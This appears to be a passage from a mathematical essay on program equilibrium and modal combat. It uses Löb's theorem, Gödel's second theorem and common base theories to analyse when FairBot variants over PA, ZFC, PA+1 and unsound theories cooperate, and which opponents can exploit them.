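Con(PA) is true, so the right-hand side has the same truth value as FairBot's condition. But the two programs defect against each other, and this follows directly from the definitions. Write w for "WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with FairBot" and f for "FairBot cooperates with WaitFairBot₀". Then PA proves

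w ↔ (Con(PA) ∧ □f) and f ↔ □w.

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves w. But PA proves w → Con(PA), so a proof of w would give a proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA is consistent. FairBot therefore defects, which makes f false. Since PA is sound, it does not prove f, so WaitFairBot₀ defects too, and each player gets 1 instead of 2.

The method of levels gives the same answer:

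| Level | Con(PA) | w | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true |
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 and above | true | false | false |

Repeating the five-line proof fails at line 1. For that line, PA would have to prove □f → w, which means that if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, then WaitFairBot₀ cooperates. PA can prove this only with the extra assumption that PA is consistent, Con(PA). Anyone who believes this assumption can see that it makes no difference, but FairBot acts only on proofs in PA.

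Any true sentence that PA cannot prove has the same effect as Con(PA). Suppose that, for some fixed sentence r, a program cooperates if and only if r is true and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA proves r, as it proves 2 + 2 = 4, then line 1 still holds and the program cooperates with FairBot. If r is true but PA does not prove it, then PA cannot prove that the program cooperates, and both players defect. A change to a program that makes no difference may therefore prevent cooperation unless PA can prove that it makes no difference. A FairBot that searches in PA+1, where Con(PA) is an axiom, does cooperate with WaitFairBot₀.

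As K grows, stronger opponents also fail to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve it for all large enough K. They omit the proof because it is long and give only a hint, which uses the method of levels. They take the result as a sign that every modal agent has limited predictive power.

WaitFairBot₀ is also relevant to the post *Is there only one FairBot?*, which suggests that perhaps every rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A reply, whose writer had help from the AI model Claude, settles the question in two parts.

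The suggestion is correct for formulas without a box inside another box. Such a program can respond only to whether PA proves Q, whether PA proves ¬Q, and whether PA is consistent. Suppose that PA is consistent and does not prove Q. Then the opponent may defect, and an unexploitable program has to defect as well. The programmer can choose only what to do if a consistent PA proves Q, and what to do if PA is inconsistent. This leaves four programs, which cooperate under the following conditions:

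- never;
- only if PA is inconsistent;
- only if PA is consistent and proves Q;
- whenever PA proves Q.

WaitFairBot₀ is the program that requires PA to be consistent and to prove Q. It defects even against an exact copy of itself, because PA would have to prove Con(PA) to prove that either copy cooperates. The first two programs also defect against themselves, if PA is consistent. Only FairBot, the last on the list, cooperates with itself.

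If boxes can stand inside boxes, the suggestion is false. The reply's counterexample is a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates:

P ↔ □□Q.

If PA is sound, □□Q is true only if □Q is true, and □Q is true only if Q is, so the program is unexploitable. It also cooperates with itself and with FairBot. Its condition, like WaitFairBot₀'s, has the same truth value as FairBot's but is not provably equivalent to it. But here PA proves □Q → □□Q, by the third derivability condition. So PA can prove that if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, this program cooperates, and line 1 of the argument holds. PA cannot prove the converse, □□Q → □Q, but the argument does not use it.

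The missing converse does matter to an opponent that checks how the program treats defectors. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot but does not prove this of the □□Q program. To do so, PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥, which is equivalent in PA to the consistency of PA+1. PrudentBot requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates with FairBot and defects against the □□Q program.

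### An opponent that simulates instead of proving

FairBot can also cooperate with a program that doesn't search for proofs. The *ε-grounded Fair Bot*, which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2019, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but each has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

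The drawback of this rule is that the program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4. A player who submits DefectBot against the ε-grounded Fair Bot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. This is more than 3 only if ε exceeds 2/3, so ε can be as large as 2/3 in equilibrium. With the payoffs in Critch's table, the average is 1 + 2ε and the limit is 1/2.

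Oesterheld asks whether programs that reach cooperation in such different ways can cooperate with each other. Let f stand for "FairBot cooperates" and e for "the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates". FairBot's definition gives PA ⊢ □e → f. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded Fair Bot does too, since it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's C, so PA ⊢ f → e. Together these give PA ⊢ □e → e, and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ e. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded Fair Bot also cooperates. Oesterheld explains the result by comparing the match to a game against a copy. The ε-grounded Fair Bot is not a modal agent, because it responds to what FairBot does and not to what PA can prove about FairBot, but the same kind of argument from Löb's theorem still works.

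Randomness complicates this proof because PA deals with fixed facts about numbers, while the ε-grounded Fair Bot may act differently each time it runs. Oesterheld treats the random choices as an extra input, an endless string of zeros and ones that the computer generates before the game. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program cooperates immediately when the first n digits are all 0, and otherwise it simulates its opponent. Once the string is fixed, the program is deterministic. The proof needs only two cases, strings that begin with n zeros and strings that don't, and in each case the program cooperates if FairBot does. Proving in PA that two ε-grounded Fair Bots finish their game with probability 1 would be harder, but the match with FairBot doesn't require this.

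Oesterheld's note also covers *CIMCIC* ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent"), a design by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, which is the same condition as in Payor's first program, □(P → Q). Against the ε-grounded Fair Bot, PA proves this implication directly from the Fair Bot's code, so both programs cooperate. The argument does not need Löb's theorem.

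With suitable settings, any two programs from a group that includes FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded Fair Bot and a version of PrudentBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all of them. FairBot defects in return because it finds no proof that CliqueBot cooperates. The ε-grounded Fair Bot usually copies CliqueBot's defection, but with probability ε it cooperates and gets nothing.

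## Peano arithmetic against ZFC

Programmers who write FairBots may choose different axioms. Suppose one FairBot searches for proofs in PA and its opponent searches in ZFC. The first program must then find a proof in PA, which deals only with numbers, about the result of a search through proofs in set theory. The two programs still cooperate, and the argument for this requires little more than that ZFC contains arithmetic and that PA can prove it does.

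### A brief remark and its three conditions

Barasz and colleagues deal with differing theories in a short remark after their theorem about FairBot. Two FairBots can use different theories, according to the remark, if a third theory with certain properties exists. Call the programs' theories T₁ and T₂, and call the third theory B, the *common base theory*. The conditions are:

- *Löb's theorem for B*: if B proves □_B φ → φ, then B proves φ.
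- *Inclusion*: T₁ and T₂ both prove everything that B proves.
- *Provable inclusion*: B proves that T₁ and T₂ both prove everything that B proves.

LaVictoire and colleagues repeat the remark almost word for word. Neither paper proves it or works through the case of ZFC, so the derivation below fills in the steps. The original phrase, a system "in which Löbian statements are true", is imprecise, and its natural reading is that Löb's theorem holds for B. The remark also omits the requirement that B can follow the two source codes, which the five-line proof for two FairBots over PA meets "by inspection".

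### The general derivation

Let F₁ be a FairBot over T₁ and F₂ a FairBot over T₂. Let a be the statement "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and b the statement "F₂ cooperates with F₁". Let □₁ and □₂ denote provability in T₁ and T₂, respectively.

| Line | B proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □₁b → a, and □₂a → b | the two source codes |
| 2 | □_B(a ∧ b) → (□_B b ∧ □_B a) | derivability conditions for B |
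| 3 | □_B b → □₁b, and □_B a → □₂a | provable inclusion |
| 4 | □_B(a ∧ b) → (□₁b ∧ □₂a) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □_B(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b) | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | a ∧ b | Löb's theorem for B |

The table ends with a theorem of B, but F₁ searches for proofs in T₁ and F₂ searches in T₂. Both theories include B, so they prove everything B proves. Since B proves b, F₁ finds a proof in T₁ that its opponent cooperates, and F₁ returns C. B also proves a, so F₂ finds the corresponding proof in T₂ and returns C.

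It may seem that inclusion should be enough for line 3 as well. If B does prove b, then T₁ proves b, and B can confirm this because it is a true Σ1 sentence. But at line 3 we don't yet know whether B proves b. B has to prove the conditional "if B proves b, then T₁ proves b" without a proof of b to inspect, so it needs a general method for turning proofs in B into proofs in T₁. (Strictly, the derivation uses this conditional only for the sentences a and b.)

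Provable inclusion does not guarantee inclusion either, unless B is Σ1-sound, in which case any proof that B proves to exist does exist. For example, if B is PA + ¬Con(PA) and T₁ is PA, then B proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore that PA proves every sentence, including every theorem of B. But PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), which is a theorem of B, so inclusion fails.

No step assumes that T₁ or T₂ is sound, or even consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, the FairBot over ZFC would find a proof that its opponent cooperates, because every statement would be provable in ZFC. The FairBot over PA would find the same proof in PA as before, so the two would still cooperate. However, the FairBot over ZFC would no longer be safe against a defector.

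For the match between PA and ZFC, let B be PA. Löb's theorem holds for PA, and PA trivially includes itself, so only the claims about ZFC remain to be checked.

### Sentences about programs in the language of sets

ZFC has no symbols for 0, addition or multiplication. Its only basic relations are equality and membership, ∈. A FairBot over ZFC therefore can't search directly for a proof of the arithmetic sentence a. It needs a sentence of set theory that expresses a.

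Joosten (2016), in *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic*, defines a translation between two such languages as a formula δ(x), which picks out the objects that play the role of numbers, together with a formula of the new language for each basic symbol of the old one. "And", "or" and "not" stay as they are, but quantifiers range only over the chosen objects. "For all x, φ" becomes "for all x, if δ(x), then φ*", where φ* is the translation of φ, and "there is an x such that φ" becomes "there is an x such that δ(x) and φ*". A translation is an *interpretation* if the new theory proves the translation of every axiom of the old one.

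The usual translation of arithmetic into set theory takes 0 to be the empty set and each other number to be the set of all smaller numbers. For example, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and n + 1 is n ∪ {n}. The axiom of infinity provides a set ω that contains exactly these numbers, and δ(x) is the formula x ∈ ω. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes this translation as replacing each "for all x" with "for all x in the set of natural numbers". The sentence a says that some number codes a complete run of F₁ on the code of F₂, ending in C. Its translation a* says that some *set* belongs to ω and codes such a run.

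Even a set theory without the axiom of infinity can interpret PA. *On interpretations of bounded arithmetic and bounded set theory* (2008) presents an interpretation, noted earlier by Kaye and Wong, that uses all the ordinals (the sets that extend the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on) as the numbers. This would fail in ZFC, where the ordinals continue past the finite ones. PA proves that every number except 0 is a successor, but the ordinal ω is neither 0 nor a successor, so the formula δ(x) has to exclude it.

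ZFC proves the translations of PA's axioms. The axioms for addition and multiplication are routine. For an induction axiom, suppose that 0 has some property and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. ZFC proves that the members of ω with this property form a set. Since ω is the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, every member of ω has the property. The same argument works for every property that arithmetic can express, so one template gives a ZFC proof of each of PA's infinitely many induction axioms.

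### How PA checks the translation

Provable inclusion now says that, for every arithmetical sentence φ,

PA ⊢ □φ → □_ZFC φ*.

To prove this, PA needs a procedure that turns any PA-proof of φ into a ZFC-proof of φ*. The procedure goes through the PA-proof line by line, replacing each axiom with a ZFC-proof of its translation and each logical step with the corresponding step between translated formulas.

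Some steps of a PA proof need extra lines when translated into ZFC. In PA, "every x has property φ" leads directly to "2 has property φ". In ZFC, the translated premise covers only members of ω, so the new proof must also show that 2 belongs to ω. Joosten similarly translates a formula with free variables as "if these variables stand for numbers, then φ*", and shows that the translation of a whole proof is again a proof.

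The procedure only rearranges text, so PA can describe it as a calculation with code numbers. PA proves by induction on the number of lines that the procedure always produces a correct ZFC proof. For this, PA only has to prove that certain texts pass ZFC's test for proofs, not that ZFC is consistent or that any theorem of ZFC is true.

Joosten distinguishes the claim that every translated axiom has a proof from the claim that every translated *theorem* has one. A single proof may use many axioms, and to combine the proofs of their translations, a theory has to prove that some number bounds them all. PA proves the general principle that such bounds exist. S¹₂, a weak arithmetic designed around fast computations, does not prove in general that the first claim implies the second. But if S¹₂ proves the first claim for a particular translation, it also proves the second for that translation.

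Other translations work equally well. A programmer could define n + 1 as {n} instead of n ∪ {n}, and the FairBot over ZFC would then search for a proof of a different sentence about sets. Joosten notes that people don't usually think of ZFC as having one fixed version of the numbers. The derivation works with any version for which PA can carry out the check.

### How each program gets the other's axioms

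The programmers do not have to announce which axioms they chose. A FairBot over ZFC contains a proof checker with a routine that decides whether a given line is an axiom. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but all except a few are instances of two patterns, so the routine can be short. The FairBot over PA receives this routine as part of its opponent's source code.

In the derivation, □_ZFC a* means that the checker in the opponent's code accepts some text as a proof of a*. The name "ZFC" does not appear in that statement. In the definitions of *Feferman Interpretability* (2024), a theory likewise comes with a formula that represents its set of axioms. The way a checker defines a proof can therefore matter as well as the theorems it accepts, since PA might be unable to prove that an unusual checker accepts all of PA's theorems.

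Joosten also requires that a computer can recognise axioms in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text. The standard axioms of PA and ZFC meet this requirement. Any theory whose axioms a computer can recognise at all also has a list of axioms that meets it, although this list may differ from the original.

Neither program adopts its opponent's axioms. The FairBot over PA reasons only in PA, and the axiom of infinity appears in its proofs only as a string of symbols that the other program's checker accepts. Neither program contains B or any instruction to look for a common base.

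### Why ZFC cannot be the base

ZFC can't replace PA as the base theory in this match. ZFC proves Con(PA) and PA does not, so inclusion fails. Provable inclusion also fails if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC proved inclusion, it would prove that PA proves Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, which ZFC also proves, it would then prove that PA is inconsistent, contradicting its theorem Con(PA). The derivation would break at line 3, where a proof of b in ZFC would have to yield a proof of b in PA, the only kind that the FairBot over PA accepts.

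A common base can never prove more than either program's theory, and it can prove much less. PA, for example, serves as the base for FairBots over PA+1, PA+2, ZFC, and ZFC with further axioms about very large sets, and any two of these programs cooperate. A programmer can add an axiom to ZFC without telling anyone, because the theories still have PA in common.

### A proof that applies Löb's theorem to ZFC

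The three conditions are sufficient, but the remark does not claim that they are necessary. A different proof applies Löb's theorem to ZFC directly. Let a be "the FairBot over PA cooperates" and b "the FairBot over ZFC cooperates", and leave out the asterisks for translation. Then ZFC proves each step of the chain

□_ZFC a → □□_ZFC a → □b → a.

The first arrow holds because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, and □_ZFC a is a Σ1 sentence. For the middle arrow, PA proves from the source code that □_ZFC a implies b. The last arrow holds by the definition of the FairBot over PA. The two ends of the chain give ZFC ⊢ □_ZFC a → a, so by Löb's theorem ZFC proves a, and the FairBot over ZFC cooperates. PA then proves that this ZFC proof exists, so it proves b, and the FairBot over PA cooperates too.

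This argument doesn't use the fact that ZFC includes PA. It belongs to *bimodal provability logic*, which has one box for each of two theories. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026) studies a logic called CS, in which Löb's theorem holds for each box and, whenever one theory proves something, the other proves that the first theory proves it. The argument needs only these principles. Adding inclusion, □₀φ → □₁φ, gives a stronger logic called CSM. According to *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2025), every other bimodal provability logic contains CS. The theories still have to share some arithmetic, because each must be able to verify the results of the other's search.

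The FairBots over PA and ZFC cooperate with each other, but they can act differently against the same opponent. WaitFairBot₀, whose condition for cooperating includes Con(PA), and the FairBot over PA defect against each other, while WaitFairBot₀ and the FairBot over ZFC cooperate. Let w mean "WaitFairBot₀ cooperates" and f mean "the FairBot over ZFC cooperates". If PA proves f, then ZFC proves that PA proves f. ZFC also proves Con(PA), so it proves w, and f follows. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □f → f, and by Löb's theorem PA proves f. Since PA is consistent, WaitFairBot₀ cooperates, and the FairBot over ZFC finds the proof of w and cooperates too.

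### How weak the base can be

A FairBot may also use a theory weaker than PA. For example, *IΣ₁* has PA's axioms for addition and multiplication but allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas. A match between a FairBot over IΣ₁ and a FairBot over ZFC can use IΣ₁ as its base, but not PA, because PA proves sentences that IΣ₁ does not. In general, a weaker base covers more pairs of theories.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean 4 to verify that Löb's theorem follows from the derivability conditions, and that these conditions hold for arithmetical theories that contain IΣ₁. The paper separates the theory whose proofs are being studied from the theory that proves facts about those proofs, and the two may have different languages. But it states the condition □φ → □□φ only for a single language. The inner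 □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, so it needs a translation before it can go inside a box for set theory.

*Elementary arithmetic* (EA) is even weaker than Peano arithmetic. It allows induction only for formulas in which every quantifier has an explicit upper bound, and adds an axiom that powers such as 2ˣ always exist. The derivability conditions also hold for EA with the usual ways of coding proofs, according to *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026). EA can also verify the translation of proofs into set theory, so a FairBot over EA and a FairBot over ZFC cooperate.

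S¹₂ does not prove that 2ˣ exists for every x, but *Feferman Interpretability* counts it among the theories that prove the derivability conditions. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) adds that the formula for the axioms must be simple enough. The usual proof of □φ → □□φ relies on a general fact about Σ1 sentences, and Saitou and Noguchi note that whether S¹₂ proves that fact is an open problem. Joosten explains that the difficulty arises because a proof of a true Σ1 sentence can be enormously longer than the numbers that make the sentence true, and S¹₂ can't show that numbers so large exist. A sharper version of the fact, restricted to a narrower class of sentences that includes □φ, avoids this problem.

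Line 1 of the derivation raises a similar difficulty if the players are actual search programs. Such a program may have to test exponentially many texts before it reaches a proof of n symbols, and the code number for a record of the whole run is even larger. EA proves that this record exists, but S¹₂ has no general way to prove it. Barasz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating a player as a formula that is true when a proof exists, which makes line 1 hold by definition.

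*Robinson arithmetic*, or Q, has no induction and does not prove that x + y = y + x. The derivability conditions, in particular □φ → □□φ, may fail for it. Yet Q satisfies Löb's theorem, as Visser (2026) explains in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*. The method goes back to Pavel Pudlák, who showed that Q can define an initial stretch of the numbers on which the axioms of S¹₂ hold. The proof of Löb's theorem can use that stretch instead of all the numbers.

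A base needs more than Löb's theorem, because line 2 also requires B to split a proof of a ∧ b into proofs of a and of b. Visser considers PA⁻, which has the ordinary algebraic laws for addition, multiplication and order but no induction. With a suitable way of coding proofs, PA⁻ satisfies Löb's theorem and the derivability conditions that line 2 uses, though probably not all the laws of GL. The remaining requirements concern the source codes and provable inclusion. Provable inclusion is easy if the programs' proof checkers just add axioms to those of PA⁻. It is much harder for ZFC, because PA⁻ would have to verify the translation of whole proofs without induction. Nobody appears to have worked out whether it can.

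A 1976 theorem by Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson illustrates how little PA⁻ can prove about proofs. Take a toy theory whose only sentences are ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥, with ⊥ → ⊥ as its one axiom and modus ponens as its one rule. ⊥ is unprovable in this theory, since the rule yields ⊥ only from an earlier ⊥. But PA⁻ does not prove this, at least under the coding of proofs that they used. They constructed a structure that satisfies PA⁻ and contains an infinitely long "proof" of ⊥. It starts with endless copies of the axiom and ends with endless copies of ⊥, each of which has another ⊥ before it. Induction would rule this out by showing that some ⊥ must come first.

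The logician Georg Kreisel argued that results of this kind have no philosophical interest. He thought that if a theory can't prove the basic properties of provability, its formula for "provable" does not express provability in that theory. Visser disagrees, arguing that the formula can get its meaning from the ordinary numbers, whichever theory one uses to reason about it. The outcome of the match between two FairBots does not depend on who is right. Each program searches for a proof of a particular string of symbols, and if B proves that string, inclusion ensures that the search succeeds, whatever the formulas mean within B.

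## Two theories that contradict each other, and what protects a program from exploitation

ZFC proves more than PA, but the two never disagree about a sentence that PA can prove. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues mention an example in a parenthesis, and LaVictoire and colleagues repeat it. One FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom Con(PA), and the other searches in S, which is PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA). Any theory that includes both PA+1 and S is inconsistent. Neither paper works through the match, so the steps below are derived from the definitions.

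### How a theory can be consistent and wrong

By Gödel's second theorem, S is consistent if PA is, even though S asserts that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. For any particular number, such as 1,000, S can prove by a finite calculation that the number does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1. S also proves that some number does code one. These results don't contradict each other, because a proof is finite and can't combine infinitely many separate cases into the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Logicians call such a theory *ω-inconsistent*.

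Such theories describe structures called *non-standard models*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. These models contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "infinite" objects that also obey the axioms of PA. In a model of S, one of these extra objects has the arithmetical properties of a code for a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not correspond to any text that a person or a computer could write down.

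### Two proofs that the programs cooperate

Each theory is PA plus one axiom, so PA can serve as the common base theory. Löb's theorem holds for PA, and PA can verify that both theories prove everything it proves, because a PA-proof is already a proof in PA+1 and in S. The general derivation from a common base then shows that PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each program can find this proof in its own theory. The proof uses neither Con(PA) nor ¬Con(PA), so the disagreement doesn't affect it.

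A shorter argument for this pair uses the false axiom and does not need Löb's theorem. Let F₁ be the FairBot over PA+1 and F₂ the FairBot over S. Let a be the statement "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and b the statement "F₂ cooperates with F₁". By definition, a is equivalent to □_PA+1 b, and b is equivalent to □_S a.

1. S proves that PA is inconsistent, since this is its extra axiom.
2. S therefore proves that PA+1 is inconsistent too, and that PA+1 proves every sentence, including b.
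3. From F₁'s source code, S concludes a.
4. F₂ finds this proof of a and cooperates, so b is true.
5. The proof of a in S exists, so "S proves a" is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA+1 proves it.
6. From F₂'s source code, PA+1 concludes b. F₁ finds this proof and cooperates.

The argument in S starts from a false premise, the inconsistency of PA, and reaches the true conclusion that F₁ cooperates. PA+1 refutes that premise, but it can still verify that the argument is a formal proof in S. F₁ only needs to prove that F₂ will find this proof and act on it.

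The same argument works if F₁ uses PA, ZFC or any other theory that PA can prove includes PA. It doesn't work for two sound theories such as PA and ZFC, because neither proves that the other is inconsistent.

### An opponent that exploits the false axiom

These proofs establish cooperation without assuming that either theory is sound, but soundness matters for safety from exploitation. FairBot over T cooperates only if T proves that its opponent will, so it is unexploitable if everything T proves about its opponents' cooperation is true. S proves a falsehood that an opponent can exploit.

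Consider a program X that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. Its arithmetical formula is □⊥, whatever the opponent. The discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?* includes this formula among the simplest modal agents. Written as a program, it is a search:

```
def X(opponent):
    for text in all_texts():
        if is_PA_proof(text, "0 = 1"):
            return C
```

If PA is consistent, the loop never ends. Barasz and colleagues count a player as defecting when its formula is false, so by their definition X defects against everyone. A tournament between real programs would need a rule with the same effect, such as counting a program with no output as a defector.

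S has □⊥ as a theorem, so S proves that X cooperates with F₂. F₂ finds the proof and cooperates, but X defects. With the payoffs used so far, F₂ gets 0 and X gets 3. X makes the same moves as DefectBot, yet F₂ is safe against DefectBot. S proves that DefectBot returns D, and because S is consistent, it does not prove that DefectBot returns C.

X exploits only FairBots whose theories prove that PA is inconsistent. Suppose a FairBot uses PA+1 with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA+1). This theory is also consistent and has a false axiom, but it proves Con(PA), so its FairBot defects against X. To exploit this FairBot, X's programmer would have to make X search for a contradiction in PA+1 instead. More generally, if T proves a false arithmetical sentence φ, then the player that cooperates if and only if φ is true exploits the FairBot over T. When any arithmetical formula can be a player, as in Barasz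 and colleagues' definition, FairBot over T is therefore unexploitable exactly when T is sound.

The false axiom can also help F₂. A player that cooperates if and only if PA is *consistent* does cooperate, but S proves that it defects, so F₂ defects against it and gets 3.

An inconsistent theory is worse than S, because it proves every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates with this FairBot". A FairBot over such a theory finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, whatever the opponent is, so it behaves like CooperateBot. The table compares four FairBots, assuming PA is sound. Each cell gives the FairBot's move first.

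| FairBot over | DefectBot | Cooperates iff PA is inconsistent | Cooperates iff PA is consistent | Any FairBot in this table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | D, D | D, D | D, C | C, C |
| PA+1 | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| S | D, D | C, D | D, C | C, C |
| PA with the axiom 0 = 1 | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, C |

The last column is the same for every theory, so playing against other FairBots would never reveal that a FairBot's theory is unsound or even inconsistent. The FairBots over PA and PA+1 are both safe, but they play differently against the third opponent. PA cannot prove Con(PA), so its FairBot misses a chance for mutual cooperation, although it earns 3 by doing so.

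### How much of the theory has to be true

Soundness covers every sentence of arithmetic, but many opponents can exploit only certain kinds of error. The weaker requirements below also follow from the definitions.

Suppose first that the opponents are ordinary programs, which may run forever, and that a program with no output counts as a defector. "This program halts and returns C" is a Σ1 sentence, so FairBot over T is safe if T is Σ1-sound. This condition is also necessary. Every Σ1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that some search succeeds, so if T proves a false one, a program that runs the corresponding search and cooperates only if it succeeds will exploit the FairBot. X is one such program.

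A theory can be Σ1-sound and still prove other falsehoods. One example is PA with the false axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent". No ordinary program exploits a FairBot over this theory. A player could exploit it only if the player's move depended on a sentence more complicated than Σ1, such as the axiom itself, and no program can settle that sentence by a search that stops when it succeeds.

If the opponent always halts, T only has to be consistent. When the opponent returns D, a finite calculation shows this, and T can reproduce the calculation. T also proves that a program doesn't return two different outputs on the same input, so a proof in T that the opponent returns C would make T inconsistent. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic gives the right answer to any question that an algorithm can decide. Consistency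 is also necessary, since DefectBot always halts and exploits a FairBot whose theory is inconsistent.

Despite its false axiom, F₂ is therefore safe against DefectBot, CliqueBot and every other program that halts. X can exploit F₂ only because X's search never ends. If X stopped after a billion texts and returned D, S would prove that X returns D, and F₂ would defect.

Duclaux and colleagues use soundness to prove that FairBot and CIMCIC with a limited proof length are unexploitable. Their theory is PA with an axiom about two symbols for the moves. The ordinary natural numbers satisfy all its axioms, so all its theorems are true. But the programs they consider always halt, so consistency would have been enough for this conclusion. If the opponent outputs "D", there is a proof of this in the theory, so a proof of "C" would make the theory inconsistent, even if the proof of "D" is too long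 for the FairBot to find.

Duclaux and colleagues' safety results hold for every limit on proof length, because the argument for safety does not depend on how long the FairBot searches. Their results about cooperation between FairBots hold only when the limits are sufficiently large. A FairBot with a very small limit may fail to find a proof that a cooperative opponent cooperates, and it then defects.

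Even a sound theory protects a program only if the program reasons about the opponent it faces. Duclaux and colleagues also study a version of FairBot that receives a list of possible opponents with probabilities instead of the opponent's code. It looks for a proof about each program on the list, adds up the probabilities of those that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. If the list is misleading, a defector that is not on it can exploit this version of FairBot even when all the proofs are correct.

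### Each program depends on its own theory

The soundness of PA+1 is enough to keep F₁ safe against F₂, because if a sound theory proves that F₂ cooperates, then F₂ does cooperate. F₂'s theory, S, matters here only as part of F₂'s source code. A false axiom in S may affect what F₂ does, but it can't make a sound theory prove something false about F₂'s move. A programmer who chooses a sound theory therefore doesn't have to worry about which theories other programmers choose.

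By the same reasoning, an opponent's sound theory gives F₂ no protection. X contains a proof checker for PA, and PA is sound, but X still exploits F₂ because the error is in the theory that F₂ uses to predict X.

When two FairBots play each other, neither theory has to be sound or even consistent to prevent exploitation. Suppose F is a FairBot over T, G is a FairBot over T′, and F cooperates with G. Then T proves that G cooperates, and the existence of this proof is a true Σ1 sentence. If T′ contains enough arithmetic to prove true Σ1 sentences and derive F's behavior from its code, then T′ proves that F cooperates. G finds this proof and cooperates too. This rules out one FairBot cooperating while the other defects, but it does not rule out mutual defection. Proving that both cooperate still requires Löb's theorem or, for a pair such as F₁ and F₂, a special argument.

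### Why FairBot cannot prove that it is safe

A programmer might want a FairBot to check that it is safe before it plays. Let F be the FairBot over a theory T that includes PA, and let q be the sentence "X cooperates with F", where X is now any opponent. X fails to exploit F if the following holds:

if F cooperates with X, then X cooperates with F.

By F's definition, "F cooperates with X" is equivalent to □_T q. The safety claim is therefore

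□_T q → q,

which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. If T proves it, then T proves q. So T proves that F is safe against X only if T proves that X cooperates. In other words, F can prove its safety against exactly those opponents with which it cooperates, and against no opponent that it should worry about.

For DefectBot, q is false and T can refute it, so the safety claim becomes Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, T can prove Con(T) only if T is inconsistent, and in that case F cooperates with DefectBot. So if T proves that F is safe against DefectBot, F is not safe against it.

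S proves that PA is inconsistent. Since S includes PA, S also proves that S itself is inconsistent, and therefore that F₂ cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. This last theorem is false, because F₂ defects against DefectBot.

CliqueBot does not have this limitation, because PA can prove by a short argument that CliqueBot is never exploited. FairBot has the limitation because it bases its move on whether a proof exists, and a theory generally can't prove that its own theorems are true.

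A stronger theory can prove more about FairBot's safety, but adding consistency axioms one at a time is never enough. PA+1 proves that the FairBot over PA defects against DefectBot. Against the program that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, the safety claim is

□□⊥ → □⊥.

PA+1 refutes □⊥, so to prove this claim it would also have to refute □□⊥, which amounts to proving its own consistency. PA+2 proves the claim, but it cannot prove the corresponding claim for the program that cooperates if and only if PA+1 is inconsistent. In general, for every n, there is an opponent that does not exploit the FairBot over PA, but PA+n cannot prove this.

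ZFC proves that the FairBot over PA is unexploitable. ZFC can define truth for sentences about the natural numbers, prove that PA's axioms are true, and prove that each rule of proof preserves truth. But ZFC cannot prove that the FairBot over ZFC is unexploitable.

This limits a design that Barasz and colleagues mention among their open problems. Their hypothetical player cooperates only if some theory proves both that the opponent will cooperate and that the opponent is unexploitable, given the consistency of some other theory. PA with the assumption that PA is consistent is PA+1, which cannot prove that the FairBot over PA is unexploitable. The player would therefore need a stronger theory or assumption to cooperate with even the simplest FairBot.

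### Why a programmer might trust PA or ZFC

A programmer who chooses a theory for FairBot isn't limited to proofs in that theory when judging whether it is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gödel's second theorem concerns only what a theory can derive, and that people can establish the consistency of many theories by some other conclusive argument.

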